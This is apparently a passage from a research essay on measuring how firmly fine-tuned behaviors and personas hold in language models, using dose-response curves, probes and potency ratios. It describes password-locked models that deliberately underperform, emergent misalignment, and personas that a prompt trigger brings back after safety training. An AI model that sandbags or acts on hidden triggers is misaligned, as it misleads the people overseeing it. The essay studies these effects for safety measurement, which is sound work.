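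This agrees with the results on false facts, but the two-sentence Voldemort prompt in *Personascope* is an exception, since it held as well as fine-tuning did. That test used GPT-4.1, which is far more capable than the three models Maiya and colleagues used and may follow its system prompt more reliably when a user pushes back.

The eight instructions are also ambiguous in the same way as the instruction to state one's real beliefs. One of them asks the model to respond in a way that "feels true to your real identity". If training has made sarcasm the default, a sarcastic reply follows that instruction. An instruction to answer plainly, with no sarcasm, would contradict the character whatever the model's default was. The eight instructions aren't ordered by strength, and the scores average over them, so the experiment doesn't show how strong an instruction must be to reverse the behavior.

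Another of their tests avoids the ambiguity by giving no instruction about identity. The original, untrained model answers a question as an ordinary assistant, and the trained model then continues the conversation in response to "Tell me more". The ordinary reply in the context thus acts as a single counter-example. The table shows the classifier's F1 score, where 1 means it identified every character correctly.

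| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Models with more training kept their characters better after the same amount of contrary context, as the theory predicts. But the scores don't correct for how clearly each version showed its character before the ordinary reply, and a model that expresses its character more strongly will look more resistant. The second stage of training also differs from the first in kind as well as amount. It includes 2,000 conversations in which the model stays in character for ten turns, so it may have taught the models to stay in character over several turns, the skill this test measures.

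## Reversal by further training and readings from inside the model

A reversal threshold would be a more credible measure of depth if a different kind of measurement ranked the same behaviors in the same order. One option is to measure how much training against the behavior it takes to undo it. Another is to look for signs of the behavior in the model's internal activations.

### Undoing a behavior with more training

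An early experiment suggested that a small amount of training can be enough to reverse a trained behavior. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities that models already had by fine-tuning each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the locked model on good answers, without the password, and measured how much of the hidden performance returned.

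On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good answer often restored most of the performance, and 512 answers did little better than 4. The researchers had used about 1,500 coding problems to lock the model. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, recovery took a few hundred answers. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer is more informative than a multiple-choice one and harder to memorize. The model also went through the examples many times, so their number understates the amount of training. When the answers were often wrong, performance never fully recovered, however many answers the researchers used.

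Fine-tuning on one hidden ability also unlocked others, including some behind different passwords, so it seems to have removed a general habit of answering badly. One correct example in the prompt wasn't enough to reverse that habit, since every MMLU prompt already included a correctly answered question and the locked model had still learned to answer badly. The study didn't test whether hundreds of correct examples would have worked.

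More training on a behavior can make it easier to reverse, contrary to what we would expect if more training instilled the behavior more deeply. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a wanted behavior, either positive film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. The models with more of the first training performed better before the opposing training, but their performance fell faster during it and ended up worse.

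Ji and colleagues call this rebound. They argue that a model tends to return to the patterns of its main training, which uses far more text than fine-tuning. They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the larger dataset is the stiffer spring and stretches less under the same force. This comparison explains why fine-tuning is easier to undo than main training, but it doesn't explain rebound, because a larger fine-tuning dataset should also be a stiffer spring.

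*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) links the return to examples that the aligned model predicts badly, which produce the largest updates during training. This alone wouldn't make a firmer model easier to reverse. If training adjusts only the log-odds of the opposing behavior, each step raises them in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the behavior's current probability. The increase per step is almost the same at odds of 1 to 1,000 as at 1 to 1,000,000, so a model starting at 1 to 1,000,000 needs nearly twice as many steps to reach even odds. If rebound is general, it must come from something this simple account leaves out.

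Rebound also grew with model size and with the amount of main training, so the same number of opposing examples has different effects in different models. This appears to conflict with Berczi and colleagues' finding that three more epochs of training made a persona harder to counter with examples. But Ji and colleagues reversed their models only by further training, while Berczi and colleagues used only prompts. Applying both methods to the same models could show whether the two measures rank them in opposite orders.

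Other evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model harmful on unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) finds that training on a small number of correct answers can suppress it, even when they come from a different subject, but notes that this may not be true of other kinds of misalignment. Different behaviors can also appear after different amounts of training within a single run. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a model fine-tuned on insecure code for 40 steps was misaligned on unrelated questions, while one stopped at step 8 had learned the coding task and remained aligned.

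Training steps, like conversation turns, are not a fixed unit. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* suggests measuring training by its effect. When the researchers trained all of a model's layers, the relationship between a persona's rate inside the training domain and its rate outside stayed roughly the same across training lengths, learning rates and weight decays. Two runs with different settings but the same inside rate can therefore count as roughly equal doses. This measure stops being useful once the inside rate is close to 100%.

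### How many examples is fine-tuning worth?

If the effects of fine-tuning and examples add in log-odds, a researcher could calculate how many examples have the same effect as a given amount of training. That number would depend on how many examples the prompt already contains. With the earlier values of γ = 1 and α = 0.5, fine-tuning that raises the log-odds by 2 has the same effect as adding four examples to an empty prompt. But fine-tuning that lowers them by 2 can raise a threshold of 48 examples to 79, so offsetting it takes 31 more.

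In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods directly. They trained ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, on about 343 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. All the reactions in a set came from one belief about oneself, such as being incapable or being lovable. The models then took a questionnaire written by clinicians, choosing among six replies to each situation, one for each belief. On parts of the questionnaire that training had not covered, the models chose the trained belief 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points more often than before.

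The researchers also gave untrained models the same beliefs through five kinds of prompt: a one-sentence statement, a persona description of 58 to 84 words, and that description followed by 8, 16 or 32 of the training examples. The most effective prompt for each model produced a shift of 6.7 to 21.4 points. Training therefore tended to have the larger effect on the questionnaire, even though choosing the best of five prompts afterwards favors prompting. The published shifts cover only the best prompt for each model, so they don't show how many examples would match the effect of training.

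The results for behavior were different. The table shows two of the four tasks on which Wu and colleagues compared training with prompts. Each number is the difference, in percentage points, between a model that believes it is incapable and one that believes it is capable. The prompt figure is for the strongest of three kinds of prompt: the statement, the description, and the description with 16 examples.

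| Model | "I don't know": training | "I don't know": prompt | Giving up on hard problems: training | Giving up on hard problems: prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +6.8 | +4.4 | +13.0 | +33.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | +15.8 | +2.2 | +20.9 | +32.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +11.9 | +13.4 | +10.0 | +33.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +4.8 | +8.5 | +10.5 | +27.2 |

In Qwen3 8B, training had about seven times the effect of the strongest prompt on answering "I don't know", but a smaller effect than the prompt on giving up. An exchange rate calculated from one task would therefore be badly wrong for the other. Across four tasks and four models, the strongest prompt had a larger effect than training in 12 of 16 combinations.

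Adding 16 examples to the persona description weakened the effect in 9 of the 16 combinations, so the examples didn't act as an added dose either. They may dilute the description, because they only imply the belief that it states outright. Examples alone might give a cleaner curve, but the study didn't test that.

Prompting and training may also produce different kinds of change. The persona description names some of the patterns the questionnaire measures. When the researchers controlled for how closely each reply resembled the training text, the description's specific effect on the matching belief almost disappeared, while the effect of training remained. Even when both methods shift a belief by the same amount, one shift may resist contrary evidence more than the other. Wu and colleagues didn't test this, but in tests by Slocum and colleagues, prompted beliefs gave way more easily than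 trained ones. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026), a Qwen 2.5 model told to act paranoid kept adding notes that it was an AI, whereas a model fine-tuned on paranoid behavior didn't.

### Directions and probes

Wu and colleagues also looked for the trained belief inside the model. They averaged the difference in activations between the trained and untrained models over 12 questions, which gives a direction in activation space. Such a direction is often called a persona vector when it represents a character trait. Training runs with different random seeds changed the activations in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.98, where 1 means the same direction). Researchers could compare the effects of prompts and training by measuring how far each moves a model along such a direction.

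That scale would miss part of what training does. Adding the direction to an untrained model shifted its answers by at most 60% as much as training did in Llama 3.1 8B, 42% in Gemma 4 E4B and 30% in Qwen3 8B. Two models could therefore have the same reading along the direction even if training had instilled more of the belief elsewhere in one of them.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares an internal reading with resistance to challenge more directly. It uses truth probes, like those Slocum and colleagues applied to implanted facts, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. The table compares three versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The first two learned historical characters, and the third became misaligned after training on bad medical advice. The columns show how often each model defended a false claim after a mild challenge, how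 often it used the claim in later reasoning, and how far training moved such claims toward "true" on the probe scale.

| Training | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it | Probe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 14% | 35% | +0.05 |
| Character training | 62% | 70% | +0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | +0.28 |

The model trained on 300 answers ranks last on all three measures. The order of the other two depends on the measure. The character-trained model defended its claims slightly more often, but the misaligned model had the larger probe shift. In Qwen3 8B, the misaligned model ranked first on both defense and probe shift, though only narrowly on defense. The historical characters' false claims also differed from the misaligned model's, which may explain part of the gap.

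Ranking the models by how often they show the trained behavior would give a very different order. The model trained on 300 answers almost always took on its historical character, while the misaligned model gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open questions. Yet the misaligned model was far more likely to stand by its false claims. A developer who looked only at how often each behavior appeared would think the historical character was more deeply instilled.

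The probe's ranking of the methods also depends on whether it is retrained for each model. The researchers calculated how much each method favored falsehoods the character would have believed over other falsehoods from the same period. In the main comparison, this gap was 0.93 for the 300 answers, 0.86 for a system prompt and 0.56 for character training. When they retrained the probe on each model, the gap was 0.20 for character training and about zero for the 300 answers. Retraining is reasonable because heavy training can rotate the direction that separates true statements from false ones, but it also means that each model is measured with a different probe.

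A statement's probe score weakly predicts whether the model will defend it. In the models trained on 300 answers, the correlation between the two averaged 0.21. The chance of defending a statement rose from about 7% at one standard deviation below the average score to 27% at one above. Probes therefore support the rough distinction between shallow role-play and something deeper, but a small difference between two models could come from the choice of probe.

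### Hard to remove and easy to bring back

A behavior can persist through a lot of opposing training and still appear after one short prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code until it was broadly misaligned, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After all 10,000, it gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. But when a system prompt asked it to format its answers as a Python string, like those in the original training data, misaligned answers were about ten times as common. They were still rare, at 0.41%, but the original GPT-4o gave none.

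The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data in a single round of training. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without the coding prompt and 22.3% of the time with it.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested the Hitler persona, using the 90 biographical facts with a special answer format and 3,000 ordinary examples. During training, they added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to limit the persona to that prompt. In nine of ten training runs, this nearly eliminated the persona when the prompt was absent, compared with a 31% rate in models trained without the prompt. When given the prompt, those nine models gave Hitler's name almost every time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back, although the rates varied widely between runs.

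One sentence in the prompt can reverse the assistant behavior of these models, so that behavior is shallow by the prompt measure. The hidden behavior is deep by the training measure, because a trace of it can remain after 10,000 opposing examples. Password-locked models, by contrast, keep answering badly under ordinary prompts, but a few examples of further training can reverse this. So can the password, which the prompter may not know.

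The theory can describe both cases if a model has different prior log-odds for different kinds of context, as the tagged persona in GPT-4.1 suggested. Training on ordinary conversations would lower the log-odds of misalignment in such conversations and have much less effect on prompts that look like code. A claim about depth then has to specify the kind of context and the method of reversal. A company that offers a model only through a chat window mainly needs to know what users can do with prompts. A company that releases the weights also needs to know how much fine-tuning would undo its safety training.

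## Putting different models and traits on one scale

Even when the kind of context and the method of reversal are fixed, researchers can compare two models only if their dose-response curves have similar shapes. Otherwise, the result depends on which point on the curve they pick. Pharmacologists face the same problem with drugs and have a rule for deciding when a single number is enough to compare two of them.

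### One ratio needs parallel curves

*Quantifying Relative Potency in Dose-Response Studies* (Dinse and Umbach, 2013) defines relative potency as the ratio of the doses of two chemicals that produce the same average response. If one drug needs three times the dose of another at every response level, whether 10%, 50% or 90%, then the ratio of three fully describes how they compare. The ratio is constant only when the two dose-response curves are parallel on a log-dose scale, meaning that one is the other shifted sideways.

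*Bioassays*, guidance from Japan's drug regulator, the PMDA, allows a relative potency to be calculated only when the curves have similar shapes. For S-shaped curves, this means the same floor, ceiling and slope, so that only the midpoints differ. The two invented models with midpoints of 5 and 100 demonstrations meet this condition, so the second needs twenty times as many demonstrations as the first to reach any given level.

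Real models may differ in slope too. Suppose the log-odds of the opposing behavior after N examples are a + s × ln N. Model A has a = −4 and s = 2, and model B has a = −3 and s = 1.

| Share of answers reversed | Examples for A | Examples for B | B's dose divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 7.4 | 20.1 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 22 | 181 | 8.2 |

At the usual threshold of 50%, B looks almost three times as firm as A, but it reaches 10% with fewer examples. The curves cross at 2.7 examples, where both models show the behavior about 12% of the time. A third model with A's slope and a = −6 would be easier to place on the same scale as A, because it would need 2.7 times as many examples at every level.

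Ritz, Cedergreen and colleagues (2006), in *Relative potency in nonsimilar dose–response curves*, recommend treating the ratio as a function of the response level when curves are not parallel. They work with herbicides, where the 90% dose matters for killing weeds and the 10% dose for sparing the crop. Developers also have reasons to choose a particular level. For a dangerous behavior that should almost never appear, the low end of the curve matters most, and B is the weaker model at that end. For a harmless stylistic habit, the 50% level may be good enough.

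Laboratories enforce the rule with limits set in advance. *Development of an In Vitro Test Method*, on a test for one component of a vaccine, required the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two slopes to lie between 0.67 and 1.50 before calculating a potency. Models A and B, with a ratio of 2, would fail. *A New Model to Calibrate a Reference Standard for Bovine Tuberculin* reports six guinea-pig trials and gives no potency for four comparisons between batches, three because the lines were not parallel and one because of significant curvature. Two language models from different companies have less in common than these batches of the same kind of product, so there is no reason to expect their curves to be parallel.

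PMDA also warns about the common practice of checking whether curves are parallel by testing for a statistically significant difference between them. Noisy data make this test easier to pass, so a careless experiment can make any two models' curves look parallel. Checking that the confidence interval for the difference falls within an acceptable range avoids this, because noisy data widen the interval and make the check harder to pass.

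Models are also hard to compare when their curves level off at different rates of the behavior. Llama 3.3 70B's average over fifteen historical personas leveled off at about 50%, while GPT-4.1's identity curve for Hitler leveled off near 90%. No dose takes Llama's curve to 70%, so the ratio of the two models' doses is undefined at that level. A researcher could compare the doses that take each model halfway to its own ceiling, but those doses produce different rates of the behavior. According to *Characterizing non-constant relative potency* (2011), the better definition of relative potency depends on whether the ceilings differ because of the chemicals or because of quirks in the data. A language model's ceiling is a property of the model if refusals cause it, but not if the judge misses some of the in-character answers.

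Under the Bayesian equation of Bigelow and colleagues, the drug-testing check would accept a difference in learning speed but reject a difference in priors, which is the difference that training is supposed to produce. Two models with the same prior log-odds and discount but different evidence strength γ have parallel curves. For example, doubling γ at α = 0.5 cuts the dose to a quarter at every level. Two models that differ only in their priors do not have parallel curves. In the worked example, the behavior with prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000 needs 6.1 times as many demonstrations as the one at 1 to 1,000 to reach 10%, 4 times as many to reach 50% and 3.1 times as many to reach 90%.

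In theory, changing the axis solves this. If a researcher plots the log-odds against N^(1−α) instead of log N, the two priors give parallel straight lines, and the vertical gap between them is the difference in prior log-odds. This requires both models to have the same α and a good estimate of its value.

### Examples, tokens or surprise

The unit of dose also affects the comparison. Counting examples treats a one-word answer and a long paragraph as equal. Counting tokens corrects for length, but models split text into tokens differently, so the same prompt can be a different dose for each model. If all the examples are equally long, switching from examples to tokens multiplies every dose by the same constant and leaves the ratios unchanged. The choice of unit matters when one trait needs longer examples than another. Even then, length is a weak guide to influence, since Nikeghbal and colleagues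 found that ten sentences of argument changed barely more answers than one sentence did.

Another unit is how much each example surprises the model that reads it. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) defines surprise as minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the example's label just before reading it. With natural logarithms, surprise is measured in nats. A label the model gave a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.7 nats, compared with 4.6 nats at 1% and 0.01 nats at 99%.

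The Bayesian theory shows why measuring doses by total surprise could make them more comparable. Suppose a persona has prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and always gives the same answer to a given question. If an ordinary assistant would give that answer half the time, the model reaches even odds after about 10 examples. If the assistant would give it nine times out of ten, the model needs about 66. The number of examples differs more than sixfold, but the total surprise is about 6.2 nats in both cases. At even odds, the persona and the assistant contribute equally to the probability of the answers so far, so that probability is twice the persona's prior probability, however many examples it took.

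Tan, Hou and colleagues tested a more modest claim by inserting one new example into a fixed prompt and measuring how far the model's general leaning toward one label moved. They used four datasets with two labels each, including one on whether two sentences paraphrase each other. On all four, more surprising examples were associated with larger shifts toward the example's label. The relationship was clearest among examples with the same label. Across labels it was sometimes unstable, because the models also tended to lean away from whichever label they had just seen.

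These results support using surprise to measure how much one example shifts one model. They don't show that two models reverse at the same total surprise, which the study wasn't designed to test. Tan, Hou and colleagues also note that their theoretical link between surprise and the size of the shift is not guaranteed.

Measuring surprise requires the probability the model gives to text in the prompt, which is available for open models but often not for commercial ones. Surprise also works better as a unit for labels than for free-text answers, where much of it comes from wording. An unusual surname can add more surprise than a cruel opinion, and nonsense adds surprise without pointing the model toward any behavior. A low efficiency in the formula of Arora and colleagues would also mean that each example counts for less than a full Bayesian update. If each counts for only a tenth, the total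 surprise at the threshold rises from about 6 nats to about 60 when the assistant would give half of the same answers. So surprise can remove differences in how informative the examples are, but not in how well the models learn from them.

### A neutral rule for comparison

To remove those differences, a developer could measure how many examples the same model needs to learn something training has no stake in, such as that round shapes are called "foo" and angular ones "vex". Dividing the reversal threshold by this number gives a corrected threshold. In the Bayesian equation, if the behavior and the neutral rule share the same γ and α, the result is

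corrected threshold = (b for the behavior / b for the rule)^(1/(1−α))

and γ has dropped out. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 for the behavior and 1 to 20 for the rule, with α at 0.5. A model with γ = 1 reverses at 48 examples and learns the rule in 9. A model with γ = 2 reverses at 12 and learns the rule in 2.2. Both have a corrected threshold of 5.3, as they should, because their priors are the same.

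This correction accounts for both where a model starts and how quickly it learns, whereas the steerability index of Miehling and colleagues accounts only for where it starts.

The correction could be wrong because the evidence rate for a made-up rule may differ from the rate for a persona, which seemed to vary even between personas in Llama 3.1 8B. If alignment training raises the evidence rate for unwanted behavior, as Wolf and colleagues suspect, the made-up rule's rate would not reflect that change. The rule must also start at the same odds in both models, but a model that has seen many puzzles about invented words may start with higher odds. Using several neutral rules would be safer than using one, and the spread between their corrections would give a rough measure of the error.

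The neutral rule is most useful when a model fails to learn it, because the corrected threshold is then undefined and the developer can avoid mistaking slow learning for firmness. The smallest Qwen3-VL model, which hardly used its examples, would probably fail to learn the rule.

### Scoring the change in answers

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, leave the dose alone and put the effect on a common scale. Their persuasion score compares the probabilities of all possible answers with and without a given piece of context:

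persuasion score = sum over answers of p(answer with context) × ln(p(answer with context) / p(answer without context))

The persuasion score is in nats, and zero means the context didn't change the model's answer probabilities. A context that raises the probability of "yes" from 1% to 50% scores 1.6, and one that raises it from 0.1% to 50% scores 2.8, so overcoming a stronger prior scores higher. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over many contexts for one question. A high value means the model's answer depends heavily on the context.

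The researchers calculated both scores for six Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion weights, on 122 kinds of factual question. The questions covered real and invented entities, and each kind had 600 contexts. Because the Pythia models' training text is public, the researchers could also count how often an entity appeared near its correct answer. These counts make it possible to compare resistance to context with the amount of relevant training, which is rare for models that somebody else trained.

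In the model with 6.9 billion weights, susceptibility was significantly lower for real entities than for invented ones on 73 of the 122 kinds of question when the questions were open-ended, and on 61 when they were yes-or-no. Pairs of entity and answer that appeared more often in the training data tended to have lower susceptibility, but the correlation was only −0.23. The highest susceptibility scores fell as frequency rose, while rare pairs had both high and low scores. Heavy exposure in training therefore seems to rule out high susceptibility, but low susceptibility is poor evidence of heavy exposure.

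The scores work less well for the yes/no questions that most persona experiments use. Contexts that persuaded the model should have higher persuasion scores than contexts that didn't, and they scored significantly higher for 59% of the open question types but only 34% of the yes/no types. Du and colleagues also used only next-token probabilities, which can't distinguish answers that begin with the same token, and they caution that the scores depend on the contexts sampled.

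Susceptibility is a mutual information, so it measures how much the answer depends on which context the prompt contains. If every context in the sample pushed a model equally far toward the same wrong answer, the score would be zero, even though every context had reversed the model's original answer. The sample therefore needs contexts that favor different answers. It also needs to be large, and *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) addresses the amount of computation required.

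The persuasion score also ignores direction. A context that moves a "yes" from 50% to 99% scores the same as one that moves it to 1%. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a targeted score, which measures how much closer the context brings the model to a chosen answer. In its simplest form, the score is the change in that answer's probability, which ranges from −1 to 1. Other versions count some wrong answers as closer to the target than others. For example, if the target is a film rating of 5, a 4 is closer than a 2.

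In a test of the simple form on Qwen 2.5 7B, a false statement preceded each of 500 questions about official languages. Some statements greatly raised the probability of the false language without making it the model's top answer, so a flip rate would record no effect in those cases.

The same gain in probability can be a very different gain in log-odds. Going from 1% to 3% and going from 50% to 52% both add 0.02 to the targeted score, but the log-odds rise by 1.1 in the first case and 0.08 in the second. For a behavior with only two sides, the change in log-odds suits this purpose better than either score, because it shows which way the behavior moved and also captures shifts when the probability is far from 50%. None of these measures replaces the dose, since each describes the effect of one piece of context.

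### Separating the model from the trait

A threshold depends on both the model and the trait, since some models give way more easily than others and some traits are harder to reverse in any model. Examiners have the same problem, because a low mark can mean a weak student or a hard question. Item response theory, a family of statistical models used in designing exams, estimates student ability and question difficulty together. In a common version, the log-odds of a right answer equal the question's slope times the student's ability minus the question's difficulty, with the subtraction done first.

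For thresholds, the equivalent is

log-odds of reversal = s × (ln N + m − d)

where m is how readily the model gives way, d is how hard the trait is to reverse, and s is the slope for that trait. Even odds come at ln N = d − m. This makes a strict prediction. If one model reverses at 10 examples and another at 40 on the first trait, and the first model reverses at 30 on a second trait, the second model must reverse at 120. Every trait must give the same ratio between the two models.

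This equation can't fit both model A and model B on one trait, because their slopes differ. Giving each model its own slope would fit them, but the ranking would again depend on the response level. The equation also needs data from many models and traits. Its predictions are the same whether the models are stubborn or the traits are difficult, so someone has to choose a reference point, such as setting the average model's m to 0.

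Evidence from training, rather than context, suggests that a scale shared across models may work well for one trait but only roughly for another. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* fitted lines relating a persona's rates inside and outside its training domain on four models, then used them to predict a fifth. The predictions explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. On one pair of domains, OLMo 3 7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. Predicting a model left out of the fit is a good way to check how well a scale works for a given trait.

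Sometimes no adjustment produces a single ranking that holds for every trait. GPT-4.1, for example, resisted the Hitler persona better than Llama did in the views it expressed, but adopted the Terminator persona sooner. An average over traits would then mostly reflect which traits the researcher chose. Two models with overlapping intervals can swap places by chance, so the researcher should first check whether the change of order is larger than the measurement error. If it is, each trait needs its own ranking. A developer who needs one number can use the lowest threshold among dangerous traits for a safety decision, or an average weighted by how often users challenge each trait for a decision about reliability.

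### A protocol

A study that aims to compare models could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the chat format, the position of the examples and the rule for ordering them, and use the same ones for every model. If the order is random, report the spread between orders as well as the average.
2. Write several sets of examples for each trait and balance the answers within each set. Write sets for two or three neutral rules as well.
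3. Test every model at zero examples and then at doubling doses, up to the longest prompt it can still process properly.
4. Fit whole curves and report the floor, the ceiling, the slope and the doses for 10%, 50% and 90%. Publish a single potency ratio only if the slopes and limits agree within a range chosen beforehand. Fit the counts themselves, because a rate of 0% has no finite log-odds. The half-success correction in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* avoids the infinity, but it turns 0 out of 20 into −3.7 and 0 out of 1,000 into −7.6.
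5. Report the share of cases that never reverse, and give their threshold as above the largest dose tested.
6. Put an interval on every threshold by resampling the example sets, since answers to the same set are not independent. Flat curves need the most data. With 100 independent answers at the true threshold, an error of 10 points in the rate puts model A between 6 and 9 examples, and model B between 13 and 30.
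7. Fine-tune copies of at least one model by known and increasing amounts, including two or more that ordinary tests score the same, and run every step on each copy. If the threshold doesn't rise with training in this series, don't use it to infer how much training another model received.
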